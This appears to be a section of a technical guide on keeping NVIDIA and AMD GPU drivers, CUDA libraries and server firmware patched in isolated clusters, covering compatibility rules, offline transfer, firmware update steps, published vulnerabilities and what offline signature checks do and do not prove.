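A branch change replaces much more than an update within a branch does. The server gets a new generation of the kernel driver and GSP firmware, and NVIDIA may have dropped support for an old GPU or operating system. Running a familiar job on one server may be enough to test an update within a branch. Before a branch change, it makes sense to run every important application, the monitoring tools and at least one job that spans several servers. A site that does this testing before the old branch expires won't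 have to do it while an urgent flaw remains unpatched.

Staff also need to confirm the fixed version before they start a transfer. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* gives the use-after-free flaw of May 2026 the same R595 and R580 thresholds as CIRCL's record of a related flaw, and includes data-centre cards. But AhnLab lists the affected R580 versions as "580.159.03 or lower", which would make the fixed release itself vulnerable. This is probably an error in AhnLab's summary of NVIDIA's bulletin. A site can avoid the ambiguity by transferring a later release from the R580 branch, such as 580.167.08, though staff can confirm which release also fixes the September flaws only from the September bulletin.

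### Which CUDA versions run on which driver

NVIDIA's three compatibility rules make driver updates much easier because not every application needs a matching update. NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* sets out what each rule requires.

CUDA drivers are backward compatible, so a program built with an earlier toolkit keeps working on later drivers without an extra package or a rebuild. Administrators can therefore patch the driver without waiting for the owners of the containers that run on it. A new driver can still cause harmless errors. On R615, for example, programs with a CUDA runtime as old as 11.2 could report errors about communication between servers, which NVIDIA removed in CUDA 13.4 Update 1.

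Minor-version compatibility lets an older driver run programs built with a newer CUDA toolkit from the same major version. Any CUDA 13 release can run on driver 580 or later, and any CUDA 12 release on 525 or later. NVIDIA's *CUDA Minor Version Compatibility* (2025) gives the example of toolkit 12.9 on driver 570, which was made for CUDA 12.8. Programs can contain PTX, an intermediate code that the driver translates when the program starts. The main limit is that an older driver can't translate PTX from a newer toolkit, so the program must contain machine code, which NVIDIA calls SASS, for the GPU in use. Some new functions also need the newer driver.

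NVIDIA's table for this rule lists a driver range for CUDA 12 of 525 up to, but not including, 580. CUDA 12 programs still run on R580 because backward compatibility applies above that limit. An administrator who misreads the table as ruling out R580 might keep a server on an expired driver branch to support its CUDA 12 containers.

Forward compatibility lets programs built with a newer major version of CUDA run on an older driver, such as CUDA 13 on R535. It needs an extra package, cuda-compat, which contains the user-mode files from a newer driver. Programs load these files instead of the host's own. According to NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility*, this works only on data-centre GPUs, certain RTX cards and Jetson boards. NVIDIA's local installers include the package, so a site can bring it in offline. NVIDIA's *CUDA Compatibility* presents these rules as a way to help organizations that update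 drivers and applications on different schedules, as most isolated clusters do.

The package does not update the old kernel driver, so a server that uses it to run CUDA 13 on R535 still has all of that driver's kernel flaws. If a container always loads its own cuda-compat files and the host's driver later becomes newer than those files, CUDA may fail to start because the combination is unsupported. Staff should check for such containers before changing driver branches.

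Together, these rules suggest updating the driver before the CUDA libraries. Old applications nearly always keep working on a newer driver, which also supports newer libraries. If a site updates the libraries first, a rebuilt container may no longer run on servers with older drivers.

### Parts that must match the driver exactly

The kernel modules, user-mode driver and GSP firmware ship together, so version mismatches occur mainly when an installation stops halfway or the old kernel module stays loaded.

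Fabric Manager is easy to forget because it is a separate package, and its full version number must match the driver's. If staff install driver 580.167.08 but leave Fabric Manager at 580.159.03, Fabric Manager won't start, and CUDA programs can't initialize even though `nvidia-smi` lists all eight GPUs. Rack-scale systems that link GPUs across servers also use a service called IMEX to share GPU memory between servers, and it should come from the same release as the driver.

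NVIDIA supplies the Linux kernel modules in an open-source and a proprietary version. Blackwell GPUs need the open modules, while the V100 and older cards work only with the proprietary ones. If a cluster has both kinds of GPU, the transfer needs to include both sets of packages.

### Preparing the files outside

Staff can choose between two formats. The first, a local repository package, is a single large file that unpacks into a folder of ordinary Linux packages and registers that folder with the server's package manager. Administrators can then install the driver with the usual commands, or copy the packages to the cluster's internal package server for every machine to use. The package manager checks the packages' signatures against NVIDIA's public key, so staff have to carry in the key as well.

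NVIDIA's standalone installer, called a runfile, is a self-extracting program that works on many Linux distributions. It is useful for a single server or an unusual system, but the package manager does not record the files it installs, which makes them harder to inventory or remove later. Mixing runfiles and packages on one server often leaves files from both, so a site should use only one format.

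Neither format includes everything. The repository package contains NVIDIA's packages but not those of the Linux distributor, such as the compiler and the kernel headers (files that describe the kernel to software built for it). Staff can reliably find the missing packages by keeping a connected machine outside the cluster with the same operating system version and installed packages. They run the update there in download-only mode, and the package manager collects all the missing dependencies. If the outside machine is more up to date than the cluster, it will skip packages that the cluster lacks. The best test is to install the collected files on a second outside machine with its network cable unplugged.

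The driver's kernel module works only with the kernel it was built for. Many sites use DKMS, a tool that builds the module on each server and rebuilds it after every kernel update. DKMS works with any kernel, but each server needs a compiler and the matching kernel headers. If someone updates the kernel without installing its headers, the build fails and the GPU won't work after the next reboot.

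Precompiled modules don't have to be built on site. Ubuntu, for example, publishes signed driver modules for its own kernels, so they load on servers with Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned kernel code. With DKMS, the site has to create its own signing key and enrol it on every server. The drawback of precompiled modules is that the kernel and driver have to be updated together. A driver fix may force a kernel update, and the transfer has to contain a module for every kernel version in the cluster. This adds little work if the servers are identical, so precompiled modules are probably the better choice for such clusters.

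### Installing, testing and going back

The update starts on one server, often called a canary. The scheduler first drains it, letting running jobs finish and sending it no new ones. Draining takes a single command in Slurm, but a training job may have days left to run, so many sites ask users to save a checkpoint and stop.

Next, an administrator stops the services that keep the driver in use, such as Fabric Manager, the persistence daemon and the monitoring agent. The administrator then installs the packages and either unloads the old kernel modules and loads the new ones, or reboots the server. Unloading is quicker than rebooting but fails if any program still has a GPU open. A reboot also confirms that the server can start unaided with the new driver. A GPU reset clears the state of the hardware after an error but does not change the loaded driver.

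A good test job for the canary has a known numerical result that staff can compare with the output after the update, because some faults in GPU software produce wrong numbers without an error message. According to the release notes, CUDA 13.4 Update 1 fixed such a fault in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which had given incorrect results for certain matrix sizes since CUDA 12.6 Update 2. When staff update only the driver, speed and stability matter most, but the same job can check those as well as the numerical result.

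If the canary works for a few days, the site can update the remaining servers in groups. A job that spans several servers should run on only one driver version, so the scheduler needs to avoid mixing updated and non-updated servers in the same job until the rollout is complete.

An isolated site can't download an old driver again if an update goes wrong, so its internal package server should keep the last working set, including Fabric Manager and the matching kernel module. Administrators should practise rolling back to that set on the canary. Rolling back also restores the flaws that the update fixed. It is easiest to roll back before anyone updates the containers, because once users have moved to CUDA 13, returning to R535 would stop their jobs unless the containers include the forward-compatibility files.

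### The GPU Operator in an isolated cluster

On Kubernetes clusters that use the GPU Operator, the driver runs from a container. NVIDIA documents an offline installation method that requires an internal registry for container images and an internal package repository for the operating system.

Outside the isolated network, staff download the operator's Helm chart, a bundle of installation settings. It lists the images the operator needs, including those for the driver, the container toolkit, the plug-in that offers GPUs to Kubernetes, and the monitoring tools. Staff download each image at the listed version, carry the files in and load them into the internal registry. They then edit the chart's settings to point every image address to that registry, and add the registry's certificate and password if it uses them. If they miss an address, the component that uses it can get stuck because it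 cannot download its image.

The standard driver container needs the package repository because it builds its kernel module at startup, fetching headers and other packages for the server's exact kernel. The administrator puts the internal repository's address in a Kubernetes configuration object and sets the operator to use it. The container may have to repeat the build after a reboot, so the repository must stay available after installation. If the repository is down when the cluster restarts after a power cut, the servers can start without usable GPUs.

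NVIDIA also offers driver images with precompiled modules for some Ubuntu kernels. These images need no package repository. A site with another kernel can build such an image outside the isolated network and carry it in. Some sites instead install the driver directly on the hosts and turn off the operator's driver component. Administrators then update the driver themselves, and the operator manages only the remaining components.

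For a later security fix, staff load the new driver image into the registry and change the version in the operator's settings. The operator then updates the servers in turn, as it would in a connected cluster. A fix for the container toolkit needs its own image, and changing the driver version doesn't install it.

### Why a host update leaves old libraries behind

When a container starts, the container toolkit mounts the host's user-mode driver, libcuda.so, into it. Containers started after a host driver update therefore use the new driver. The CUDA libraries inside an image don't change until someone rebuilds the image.

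Updating the CUDA toolkit on a host may leave the old libraries in place. NVIDIA installs each minor version in its own folder, so CUDA 12.9 and 13.4 can both be present, and a program that points to the old folder keeps using it. Popular machine-learning frameworks also install more copies of NVIDIA's libraries as separate Python packages inside each environment, and every user may have several environments on shared storage.

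Statically linked programs contain a copy of the library code they need, so there is no separate library to replace, and updating that code requires rebuilding the program. NVIDIA's compiler statically links the CUDA runtime by default, a small library that nearly every CUDA program uses.

Driver files can also have duplicates. NVIDIA's HPC SDK, a set of compilers and libraries for scientific computing, includes forward-compatibility files in its own folder, according to *CUDA Compatibility Package* (NVIDIA, 2026). Users can also install these files through the package manager conda. Anaconda's *cuda-compat* lists a version 13.1.0 last updated in December 2025, which can't include any user-mode driver fix from 2026. A program that loads this version will use it instead of the newer file on the host.

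### Finding every copy of nvJPEG

CVE-2026-65160, which stack.watch lists for November 2026, is a divide-by-zero flaw in nvJPEG. An attack that exploits it in a training cluster would probably make a job stop when it reaches a bad image, then stop again at the same image after a restart.

Staff first need to identify a fixed version. In CUDA 13.4 Update 1, NVIDIA fixed faults in nvJPEG that could cause crashes or hangs when it decoded malformed files. This appears to be the same flaw, but the release notes give no CVE number, so staff should confirm the match in the bulletin.

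Each CUDA library has its own version number, which can differ from the toolkit's. Toolkit 13.4 Update 1, for example, includes nvJPEG 13.2.3.58. An inventory script that looked for "13.4" in the library's file name would reject this patched copy, and one that read 13.2 as the toolkit version would assign it to the wrong release. The inventory needs a table that matches library versions to toolkit releases, and NVIDIA includes one in each set of release notes.

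Copies can sit in at least seven places:

| Location | How to find the copy | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit folders on the host | Package list; search for files named `libnvjpeg*` | Administrator |
| Container images, in the registry or saved in users' folders | Scan the packages and files inside each image | The image's builder |
| Python and conda environments | Package list of each environment; file search on shared storage | The environment's owner |
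| Inside another Python package | File search that allows for altered names; compare hashes | The package's developer |
| Statically linked programs | Search the program for function names such as `nvjpegCreate`; build records | The program's developer |
| Memory of running jobs | List the library files each process has open | The job's owner, by restarting it |
| Internal package index and image archive | Search by package and version | Administrator |

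The internal package index is easy to overlook. If it keeps the old Python package, the next user who creates an environment may reinstall the flawed version. Statically linked copies are the hardest to find because developers often strip function names from finished programs, and then only the build records show which programs contain the library.

A conventional vulnerability scanner covers little of this. stack.watch's *Cuda Toolkit NVIDIA Cuda Toolkit* gives four earlier nvJPEG flaws scores from 2.5 to 5.7. Tenable's *NVIDIA CUDA Toolkit &lt; 13.0 Multiple Vulnerabilities* checks for some of them using the toolkit version installed on the host, so a server with no toolkit installed would pass even if it ran 20 containers with the old library.

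The check can also raise unnecessary alarms. The other eight CVEs that stack.watch lists for September 2025 are in the inspection tools cuobjdump and nvdisasm. Containers made only for running applications usually omit these tools. A scanner that reports all 12 CVEs for such a container has checked the toolkit's version number, not the files inside.

Linux distributors' records also have gaps. Amazon packages the CUDA toolkit for its own Linux distribution, and AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-208* (2025) announced a fix for one of the four flaws on 14 October 2025, three weeks after NVIDIA's bulletin. The corrected package was version 12.9.1, but Tenable's check requires 13.0 for others in the group. A site could therefore fix one nvJPEG flaw and still have another.

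For another of the four flaws, AWS's *CVE-2025-23273* (2025) lists several separate packages, including one of C++ building blocks that is unrelated to images. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-23273* (2025) still marked Ubuntu's own toolkit package "needs evaluation" in all its long-term releases after Ubuntu 25.10 reached end of life in July 2026. An isolated site would have waited at least nine months for Ubuntu to assess a flaw that scores 2.5.

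The better method is to record the contents of every image and environment when it enters the cluster. Free tools can produce this record, called a software bill of materials, offline. When a new CVE arrives, staff search the records instead of opening 60 images. The records miss static copies and anything users build inside the cluster, so an occasional file search is still worthwhile.

A developer replacing the copies could move the whole application to CUDA 13.4 Update 1, but that release has a known fault in cuBLAS. Certain grouped matrix multiplications can give incorrect results on Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA introduced the fault in CUDA 13.4 and hadn't fixed it in Update 1. Many language models use grouped multiplications like these, so on a Blackwell cluster, a full toolkit update might replace an occasional crash with silent errors in training. It seems wiser to replace only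 nvJPEG, which NVIDIA also ships as a separate package, and leave cuBLAS at a version the site has tested. Libraries from the same major version should work together, but the combination still needs testing.

NVIDIA updates some older toolkit lines. Its *CUDA Toolkit 13.1 Update 2* includes critical cuBLAS fixes, and its *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026) for CUDA 13.2 is dated 16 July. However, the nvJPEG history in the 13.4 notes lists no fix for malformed files in either line. V100 servers are harder to patch because NVIDIA dropped their generation from its CUDA 13 libraries. They need a separate fix for CUDA 12, and staff would have to check the bulletin for one.

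Until the new copies of nvJPEG are in place, a site can reduce the risk by using a machine outside the cluster to decode each incoming JPEG with a different library and save it again as a clean file. This takes processing time and slightly reduces image quality, but it protects every copy of nvJPEG, including those the inventory missed.

### AMD's offline route

AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm, an open-source collection of libraries and tools that works with the amdgpu kernel driver. For isolated sites, AMD provides the ROCm Offline Installer Creator. Staff run it on a connected machine with the same Linux version as the cluster and select the components they want. It puts ROCm, the driver or both, with their dependencies, in a single installation file. This saves staff much of the work of finding missing packages by hand, which they have to do with NVIDIA's local repository package. Sites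 with large clusters can instead copy AMD's package repositories to an internal server.

AMD's compatibility rule is simpler and narrower than NVIDIA's, covering drivers and ROCm libraries up to about a year apart in either direction. An old ROCm container can therefore fall out of support when the driver is updated, whereas NVIDIA sets no such time limit for old CUDA programs. Duplicate libraries are just as common on AMD systems, because the ROCm version of the machine-learning framework PyTorch also includes its own copies.

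## Updating firmware and management controllers

A driver update replaces the GSP firmware but not the firmware in flash, memory that keeps its contents without power. Firmware in flash stays the same until someone writes a new version, even if staff reinstall the operating system or roll back the driver. Staff can infer the GSP firmware version from the driver version, but they need a separate inventory of the firmware in flash.

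### The firmware in a DGX B300

The 21 entries in NVIDIA's August 2026 release for the DGX B300 fall into two groups, one for each of the server's main trays:

| Tray | Firmware | Writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard | Management controller (BMC) | 24 minutes |
| Motherboard | BIOS | 9 minutes |
| Motherboard | Root-of-trust chips for the BMC and the BIOS | About 30 seconds each |
| Motherboard | Four sets of logic chips (CPLDs) | 12 to 30 minutes each |
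| Motherboard | PCIe switches, which connect devices inside the server | About 30 seconds each |
| Motherboard | BlueField-3 and Intel network cards, power supplies, two types of drive, security chip (TPM) | No estimate |
| GPU | VBIOS, root-of-trust chips, HMC, ConnectX-8 network cards, NVSwitch chips, a programmable chip (FPGA) | 11 minutes together |

The HGX Management Controller (HMC) manages the GPU board, much as the BMC manages the whole server. The CPLDs are among the simplest chips on the list, but updating them takes 74 of the 109 minutes needed to update the motherboard tray's chips one after another.

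NVIDIA releases these versions as a set. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* (2024) explains that the release number gives the year, month and build, so 26.08.1 is the first build of August 2026. The archive for the first B300 release, described in NVIDIA's *Version 25.11.1*, holds one package for each tray. The file names appear to contain build dates of 30 October for the GPU tray and 17 November for the motherboard. NVIDIA published at least five B300 sets between November 2025 and August 2026.

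Staff can update the BMC, the BIOS and other motherboard components one at a time, with the commands in NVIDIA's *Updating Firmware for Individual Motherboard Tray Components*. On the GPU tray, however, administrators have to write the firmware for the whole tray even if they want to change only the GPU's, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the B300, so a fix for one chip takes as long as a fix for all of them.

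In rack-scale systems, the components to update extend beyond the servers. NVIDIA's version list for a GB200 rack also covers the power shelves, NVLink switches, InfiniBand network and the software that manages the GPU links. The switch trays have their own update order: management controller, logic chips, BIOS, then the switch's operating system.

### Getting the files

The owner of a DGX downloads the firmware bundle by hand from NVIDIA's Enterprise Support Portal, even if the server is online. Isolation therefore adds less work for firmware than for drivers, which a connected server can fetch by itself. Some firmware is available elsewhere. For example, Vulners reproduces NVIDIA's instruction to download the fix for the B300 microcontroller flaw of March 2026 from NVIDIA's Developer Tools page.

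Owners of other makes of server normally get firmware from the server maker. Dell, for example, directs customers to its own support site for GPU firmware. The team with 11 air-gapped Dell servers had no NVIDIA support licence but could look there for its HGX H100 board firmware. The packaging of updates also varies. On Lenovo's GB300 servers, one HMC update includes both processor and GPU firmware.

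An isolated site may need to bring in a new update tool or an operating system upgrade along with the firmware bundle. The August release requires DGX OS 7.5.0 or later and recommends version 2.1.1 of nvfwupd, NVIDIA's update program. The first B300 release, nine months earlier, listed DGX OS 7.3.1 and nvfwupd 2.0.9. A DGX B200 with a VBIOS earlier than 97.00.5E.00 also needs an intermediate firmware file, which staff have to install first because a direct update to the latest version might fail. It makes sense to export the installed versions from every server before downloading anything.

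### Carrying out the update

An administrator can send the firmware through the server's operating system or through the BMC. The BMC route suits a cluster better because one machine on the management network can update many servers without depending on their operating systems. The nvfwupd program accepts a list of servers. Sites with their own automation can instead use Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers.

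NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B200 sets out this order:

1. Stop all jobs, monitoring services and other GPU activity.
2. Compare the installed versions with those in the package.
3. Update the BMC, restart it and check that it responds.
4. Update the rest of the motherboard tray with the server switched on.
5. Update the GPU tray, through the intermediate version if necessary, then switch the server off and on.
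6. Compare the versions again.
7. Copy the new BMC and BIOS firmware to their second flash partitions, if the two partitions differ.
8. Switch the server off and cut mains power for five to six minutes.
9. Update the network cards, then the TPM and the drives.

The first step applies to monitoring agents too, because many of them run `nvidia-smi` every few seconds, and even that can prevent the VBIOS update. NVIDIA also warns that a heavy workload during the update can leave a component unusable.

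The last step can require a second power cut. When staff update a ConnectX-7 card, the update tool prompts for a reboot, but NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the B200 says a reboot doesn't properly load recent versions of this firmware, so the server must lose mains power. For the B300, NVIDIA says one mains power cut activates every updated component. A site might therefore save an outage by updating the network cards before step 8, but it should test any change to the vendor's order on one server first.

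A remote power cycle can also fail to activate new firmware. Dell's management controller offers a virtual power cycle, which is meant to have the same effect as unplugging the server. A Dell notice copied by BugZero describes cases in which the NVSwitch chips kept their previous firmware after this cycle. Dell traced the problem to a limitation in the controller and recommends a different Redfish command.

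Operators should run the final version check after the server has finished starting, because NVIDIA warns that the BMC can, in rare cases, report inaccurate GPU-tray versions during startup. After a mains power cut, the BMC usually takes three minutes to become available but may take ten.

Writing firmware to both trays of a B300 takes about 46 minutes with parallel updating. The power cut specified in the B200 guide and the BMC's restart bring the outage to roughly an hour, not counting the time to start the operating system and run a test job. The driver update in NVIDIA's sample log took about four minutes.

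### When a write fails

NVIDIA usually advises retrying a failed update. Its *Troubleshooting* covers two failures caused by choosing the wrong file, such as sending the motherboard package to the GPU tray. In both cases the administrator repeats the update with the right package.

The second flash partition offers some protection because it can keep a working copy while the first receives the new version. NVIDIA's procedure copies the new version to the second partition after the version check. Because this overwrites the old version, a cautious site could also run its test job before copying. GPUs also have a recovery mode. If all eight need it, recovery can take more than 20 minutes and the task may show a "Critical" status. NVIDIA tells administrators to ignore that status and use each GPU's own result instead.

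Firmware status messages can be misleading. Before GPU-tray release 1.6.00, a ConnectX-8 card in recovery mode could still appear healthy. During a successful B200 update, NVIDIA expects one error, when the network tool fails to query an internal bridge device. Staff inside an isolated cluster can't look up unfamiliar messages online, so they should bring in the update guide, known issues and troubleshooting pages with the firmware.

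Rolling back firmware is less reliable than rolling back a driver. On the B200, the firmware for the retimers, chips that clean up fast signals, cannot return to an earlier bundle after release 26.07.1. On the B300, an administrator who downgrades the BMC has to clear its internal database because the two versions store data in incompatible formats. Rollback protection, which blocks old firmware, can prevent a downgrade altogether.

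If a component still doesn't work, the site needs the manufacturer's help. Cisco asks customers with an unresolved problem on its C880A M8, an eight-GPU server, to collect a support bundle and open a case. An isolated site first has to get permission to take the bundle out, and the manufacturer's engineers can't connect remotely to investigate. Such a site therefore benefits more than a connected one from having a spare GPU tray or an agreed replacement time.

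### AMD Instinct

Firmware for AMD's Instinct data-centre GPUs is divided the same way. The amdgpu driver loads some of it from the server's disk at startup, so those files arrive through ordinary software packages. The rest is stored in flash memory on the GPU modules and the board that holds them. AMD bundles this firmware in PLDM format, an industry standard that NVIDIA also uses, and customers generally get the bundle from their server maker.

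AMD's release notes for ROCm 7 list compatible firmware bundles next to driver versions for each GPU model, so an isolated site can match drivers and flash firmware from one page. NVIDIA customers have to compare the driver's notes with the firmware guide. AMD's method doesn't shorten the outage, though, and customers still have to wait for the server maker.

### Why firmware falls behind drivers

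The outage is the most obvious reason to postpone a firmware update. A site with 100 servers could write firmware to many of them at once, but would have to stop all their jobs and cut mains power to every server. Some newer devices shorten the outage. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card can prepare new firmware in the background while it keeps handling traffic, so only the activation and reset interrupt service.

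A failed firmware write may also disable a very expensive board, whereas staff can normally repair a bad driver by reinstalling the old one. Few administrators will take that risk promptly for a medium-severity flaw, particularly when the vendor reveals little about it. NVIDIA described the security content of its August GPU-tray firmware only as updates for "potential vulnerabilities", which gives a site little help in deciding whether to stop work for an hour.

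But postponing firmware updates can also hurt reliability. The fault that hung GPUs after about 60 days of uptime came from the VBIOS, so no driver update would have fixed it, even though it produced errors in the driver's log. NVIDIA corrected it for the B300 in GPU-tray release 1.4.30.

After a chip or software vendor releases a fix, the server maker has to build it into its own package, test it and publish it, and administrators can't shorten that wait. For example, AMI sells MegaRAC, a BMC software product, to many server makers. It published its fix for CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, on 11 March 2025. ASUS released corrected firmware for four of its motherboards in late April, about six weeks later. Those were workstation boards, so six weeks is only a rough guide for GPU servers. Isolated clusters also face transfer and maintenance delays after the server maker publishes the firmware.

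Even a company that makes both the chip and the server can bundle older firmware than it recommends. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* recommend version 40.49.1014 for its security hardening. That version seems to have been available by June 2026, but NVIDIA's August bundle for the B300 contained 40.48.1132 for the same card. Cisco tested its guide for the C880A M8 with a third version, 40.47.2526, although it may have released a newer one since. Version numbers alone don't prove that a fix is missing, because NVIDIA also adds security patches to an older, long-term line.

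Third-party code can stay outdated for much longer. B300 GPU-tray release 1.5.00 fixed three flaws, CVE-2019-11690, CVE-2021-36647 and CVE-2021-45451, which NVIDIA had identified in release 1.4.30. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* lists the same fixes and dates them to May 2026. The first flaw is in U-Boot, an open-source startup program, and the other two are in the encryption library Mbed TLS. The developers of Mbed TLS had corrected both by the end of 2021, so NVIDIA was still shipping the uncorrected code more than four years later. The B300 did not exist for most of that time, so its owners waited less than four years for fixes to flaws that were already old when the board shipped.

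### Flaws in NVIDIA's server firmware

On 4 March 2025, NVIDIA published a bulletin on the HMC of its Hopper boards, the generation that includes the H100. The more severe of the two flaws it covers scored 8.1. heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* explains that an attacker who already has administrative access to the BMC could use this flaw to get malicious code onto the system. The other flaw, CVE-2024-0141, is in the VBIOS and could allow a denial of service, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025030619* (2025). heise online misprints the year in both CVE numbers as 2025, so searching for the numbers as printed there would miss the official records.

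A similar HMC flaw, CVE-2025-23337, appeared in newer systems six months later. It also lets a BMC administrator take control of the HMC. Vulners dates NVIDIA's bulletin to 16 September 2025 and gives the flaw a score of 6.7, and GCVE (2025) lists early GB200, GB300 and B300 firmware as affected. New firmware for the GPU board fixes both flaws.

vuln.today lists three other flaws from 2025. Two are misconfigurations in HGX and DGX systems, one in the VBIOS and one in a chip called LS10, that could allow an unsafe level of debugging access. Each scored 4.2. The third is an authorization flaw in BlueField network devices, with a score of 8.7. The site marks all three "No vendor patch available", but heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reported that security patches existed for DGX, HGX and BlueField, and that nobody had reported attacks. An automated scanner that relies on the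 "no patch" label could miss an available update.

The B300 microcontroller bulletin of 24 March 2026 covered CVE-2025-33242, which scored 5.9. According to GCVE (2026), an attacker could change unsupported registers in the microcontroller that serves the ConnectX-8, which might disrupt the device or alter data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation that day and judged that an attack would not be easy to automate. Vulners lists the fixed version as 1.4, probably GPU-tray release 1.4.00, but NVIDIA's change log for that release doesn't mention the CVE. Staff who rely on the change log alone would not know that the update had a security purpose.

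The change log can also contain the first mention of a flaw. NVIDIA lists a fix for CVE-2026-98432 in B300 BMC version 01.02.08 but gives no description or score. That version is newer than the one in the August bundle. Firmware release notes and security bulletins each omit some information, so an isolated site should import both.

### Flaws in the management software

The most severe flaws were in the software that controls servers rather than in the GPU board:

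| Fix published | Product | Highest score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 | AMI MegaRAC, used in many makers' BMCs | 10.0 | New BMC firmware from the server maker |
| 9 September 2025 | NVDebug, a diagnostic tool | 9.8 | New version of the tool |
| 22 September 2026 | NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller | 9.8 | Version 2.0 |

The MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, lets an attacker who can reach a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) bypass its login. It has a CVSS 4.0 score of 10.0. Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, warned that an attacker could take control of the server, replace its firmware or permanently damage the hardware. The company confirmed the flaw on several machines, including HPE's Cray XD670, a server with eight H100 or H200 GPUs.

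On 25 June 2025, CVE-2024-54085 became the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA lists a flaw only when it has reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack. It did not identify the attackers or victims, and it marked use in ransomware campaigns as unknown, so the listing does not show how common the attacks were or whether any involved a GPU cluster. It is still much stronger evidence of danger than exists for NVIDIA's firmware flaws.

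The MegaRAC flaw also makes the Hopper HMC flaw more serious. NVIDIA scored the HMC flaw on the assumption that attackers need administrative access to the BMC, but an unpatched MegaRAC controller could give them that access without a password. An owner of a Cray XD670 therefore needed two fixes in the same month, one from NVIDIA and one from AMI. Installing the MegaRAC fix first would have closed the easier way in. Dell's iDRAC is a different product, so the first step is to find out who wrote the controller's firmware, whatever brand is on the server.

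NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller automates the life cycle of physical servers. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports 14 CVEs in the Linux versions up to 1.9: one critical, five high and eight medium. The critical flaw, CVE-2026-65113, is a hard-coded credential, a secret built into the product. Anyone who learns such a secret may be able to use it at other sites, and administrators can't remove it by changing their own passwords. The high-severity flaws include a function with no authentication, a faulty login process and a way to insert commands into the database.

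Only sites that use the controller need to act on the bulletin. They should treat version 2.0 as urgent, since an attacker who took over the controller might gain control of every server it manages. The update replaces ordinary software on the management machines, so it should not require new GPU firmware or a mains power cut. Staff can also update NVDebug, which they might carry into a cluster only when something breaks, by replacing the old copy in the site's toolkit, without touching the GPUs.

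## What a vendor signature proves when checked offline

Staff who bring a driver, a firmware bundle or a diagnostic tool into an isolated cluster have to decide, without contacting NVIDIA, whether to trust it. Most of these files have a digital signature, which any computer with the right public key can check offline. But a valid signature is only part of the evidence staff need, and some NVIDIA downloads have no signature.

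### Five separate properties

| Property | Meaning | What an offline signature check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The file hasn't changed since the vendor signed it | Whether this is true |
| Authenticity | The file came from the vendor | Whether this is true, if the site's copy of the public key is genuine |
| Freshness | The file is the current version | Nothing |
| Non-revocation | The vendor has not withdrawn the signing key | Nothing, unless staff bring in recent revocation data |
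| Freedom from flaws | The file has no vulnerabilities | Nothing |

Driver 580.159.03 fixed the May 2026 flaws. In September NVIDIA disclosed 98 more driver flaws, and many of them were probably in that version from the start. The driver's signature remained valid after the disclosure.

A checksum is a hash that the vendor publishes so that users can detect a damaged download. A match shows only that the file is intact, and only if the checksum itself is correct. Someone who can replace a driver on a USB drive can also replace the checksum file next to it, but can't produce a valid NVIDIA signature for the new driver without NVIDIA's private key.

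The program that checks signatures can have flaws too. Linux package managers use OpenPGP signatures, and GnuPG is the best-known program for handling them. After researchers disclosed flaws in GnuPG, Obenour (2025) argued in *Best practices for signature verifcation* that OpenPGP is "almost never the right choice". She also criticized two related formats, one that Linux uses for kernel modules and one for certificates. An isolated site can't act on this advice, because NVIDIA and the Linux distributors choose the formats. It can update the checking program before anything else in a transfer, though the old copy has to check the new one.

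### What each signature covers

| File | What has the signature | Whose key | How to check it offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT repository (Ubuntu, Debian) | A release file that leads to every package's hash | NVIDIA's repository key | APT, with the key installed and the repository layout intact |
| RPM repository (Red Hat, SUSE) | Each package | NVIDIA's repository key | `rpm --checksig` |
| Local repository package | The repository inside it | A key from the same package | Compare the key and the outer file's hash with separate copies |
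| Standalone installer | Nothing; NVIDIA publishes a checksum | None | Recompute the hash |
| Kernel module | The module | The Linux distributor's or the site's own | The kernel checks it on loading |
| Container image | The image's hash | NVIDIA's container key | Cosign, with a saved key and signature |
| Device firmware | The firmware image | The vendor's, with a reference in the chip | The device checks it |

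In an APT repository, NVIDIA signs a release file that contains the hashes of the package indexes. The indexes contain the hash of each package. APT checks the signature, then uses the hashes to verify a package before installing it. One signature can protect thousands of packages, but the packages themselves are unsigned, so a technician who copies only the driver packages to a USB drive has no NVIDIA signature to check offline. The transfer has to include the release file and indexes in their original layout.

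RPM packages are easier to move because each one contains its own signature. *CUDA repository setup*, in the manual for the open-source cluster management tool xCAT, describes how to copy NVIDIA's repository to a local folder for air-gapped clusters. On Red Hat systems, staff can fetch the packages individually with a download command. The packages keep their signatures, but NVIDIA has not signed any new index that the site builds for them. Administrators should therefore leave package signature checking on in the local repository's settings.

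All of these checks depend on the site having the right key. NVIDIA supplies its APT key in the cuda-keyring package, and NVIDIA's *Updating the CUDA Linux GPG Repository Key* tells users to download the package over HTTPS and install it with a command that normally doesn't check signatures. If an attacker tampered with that download, the attacker's packages could pass every later check. Sites can reduce this risk by fetching the key over two separate connections and comparing the full 40-digit fingerprint. NVIDIA's instructions identify keys by only eight digits, such as 3bf863cc, and researchers have shown that they can create a second key with the same eight digits.

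### Where the check is circular, or there is only a checksum

An older edition of NVIDIA's *CUDA Installation Guide* tells users to install the local repository package and then add the public key from the folder it unpacks. Checking the signature then shows only that the contents match the key that came with them. An attacker who rebuilt the package could include a different key and sign everything with it.

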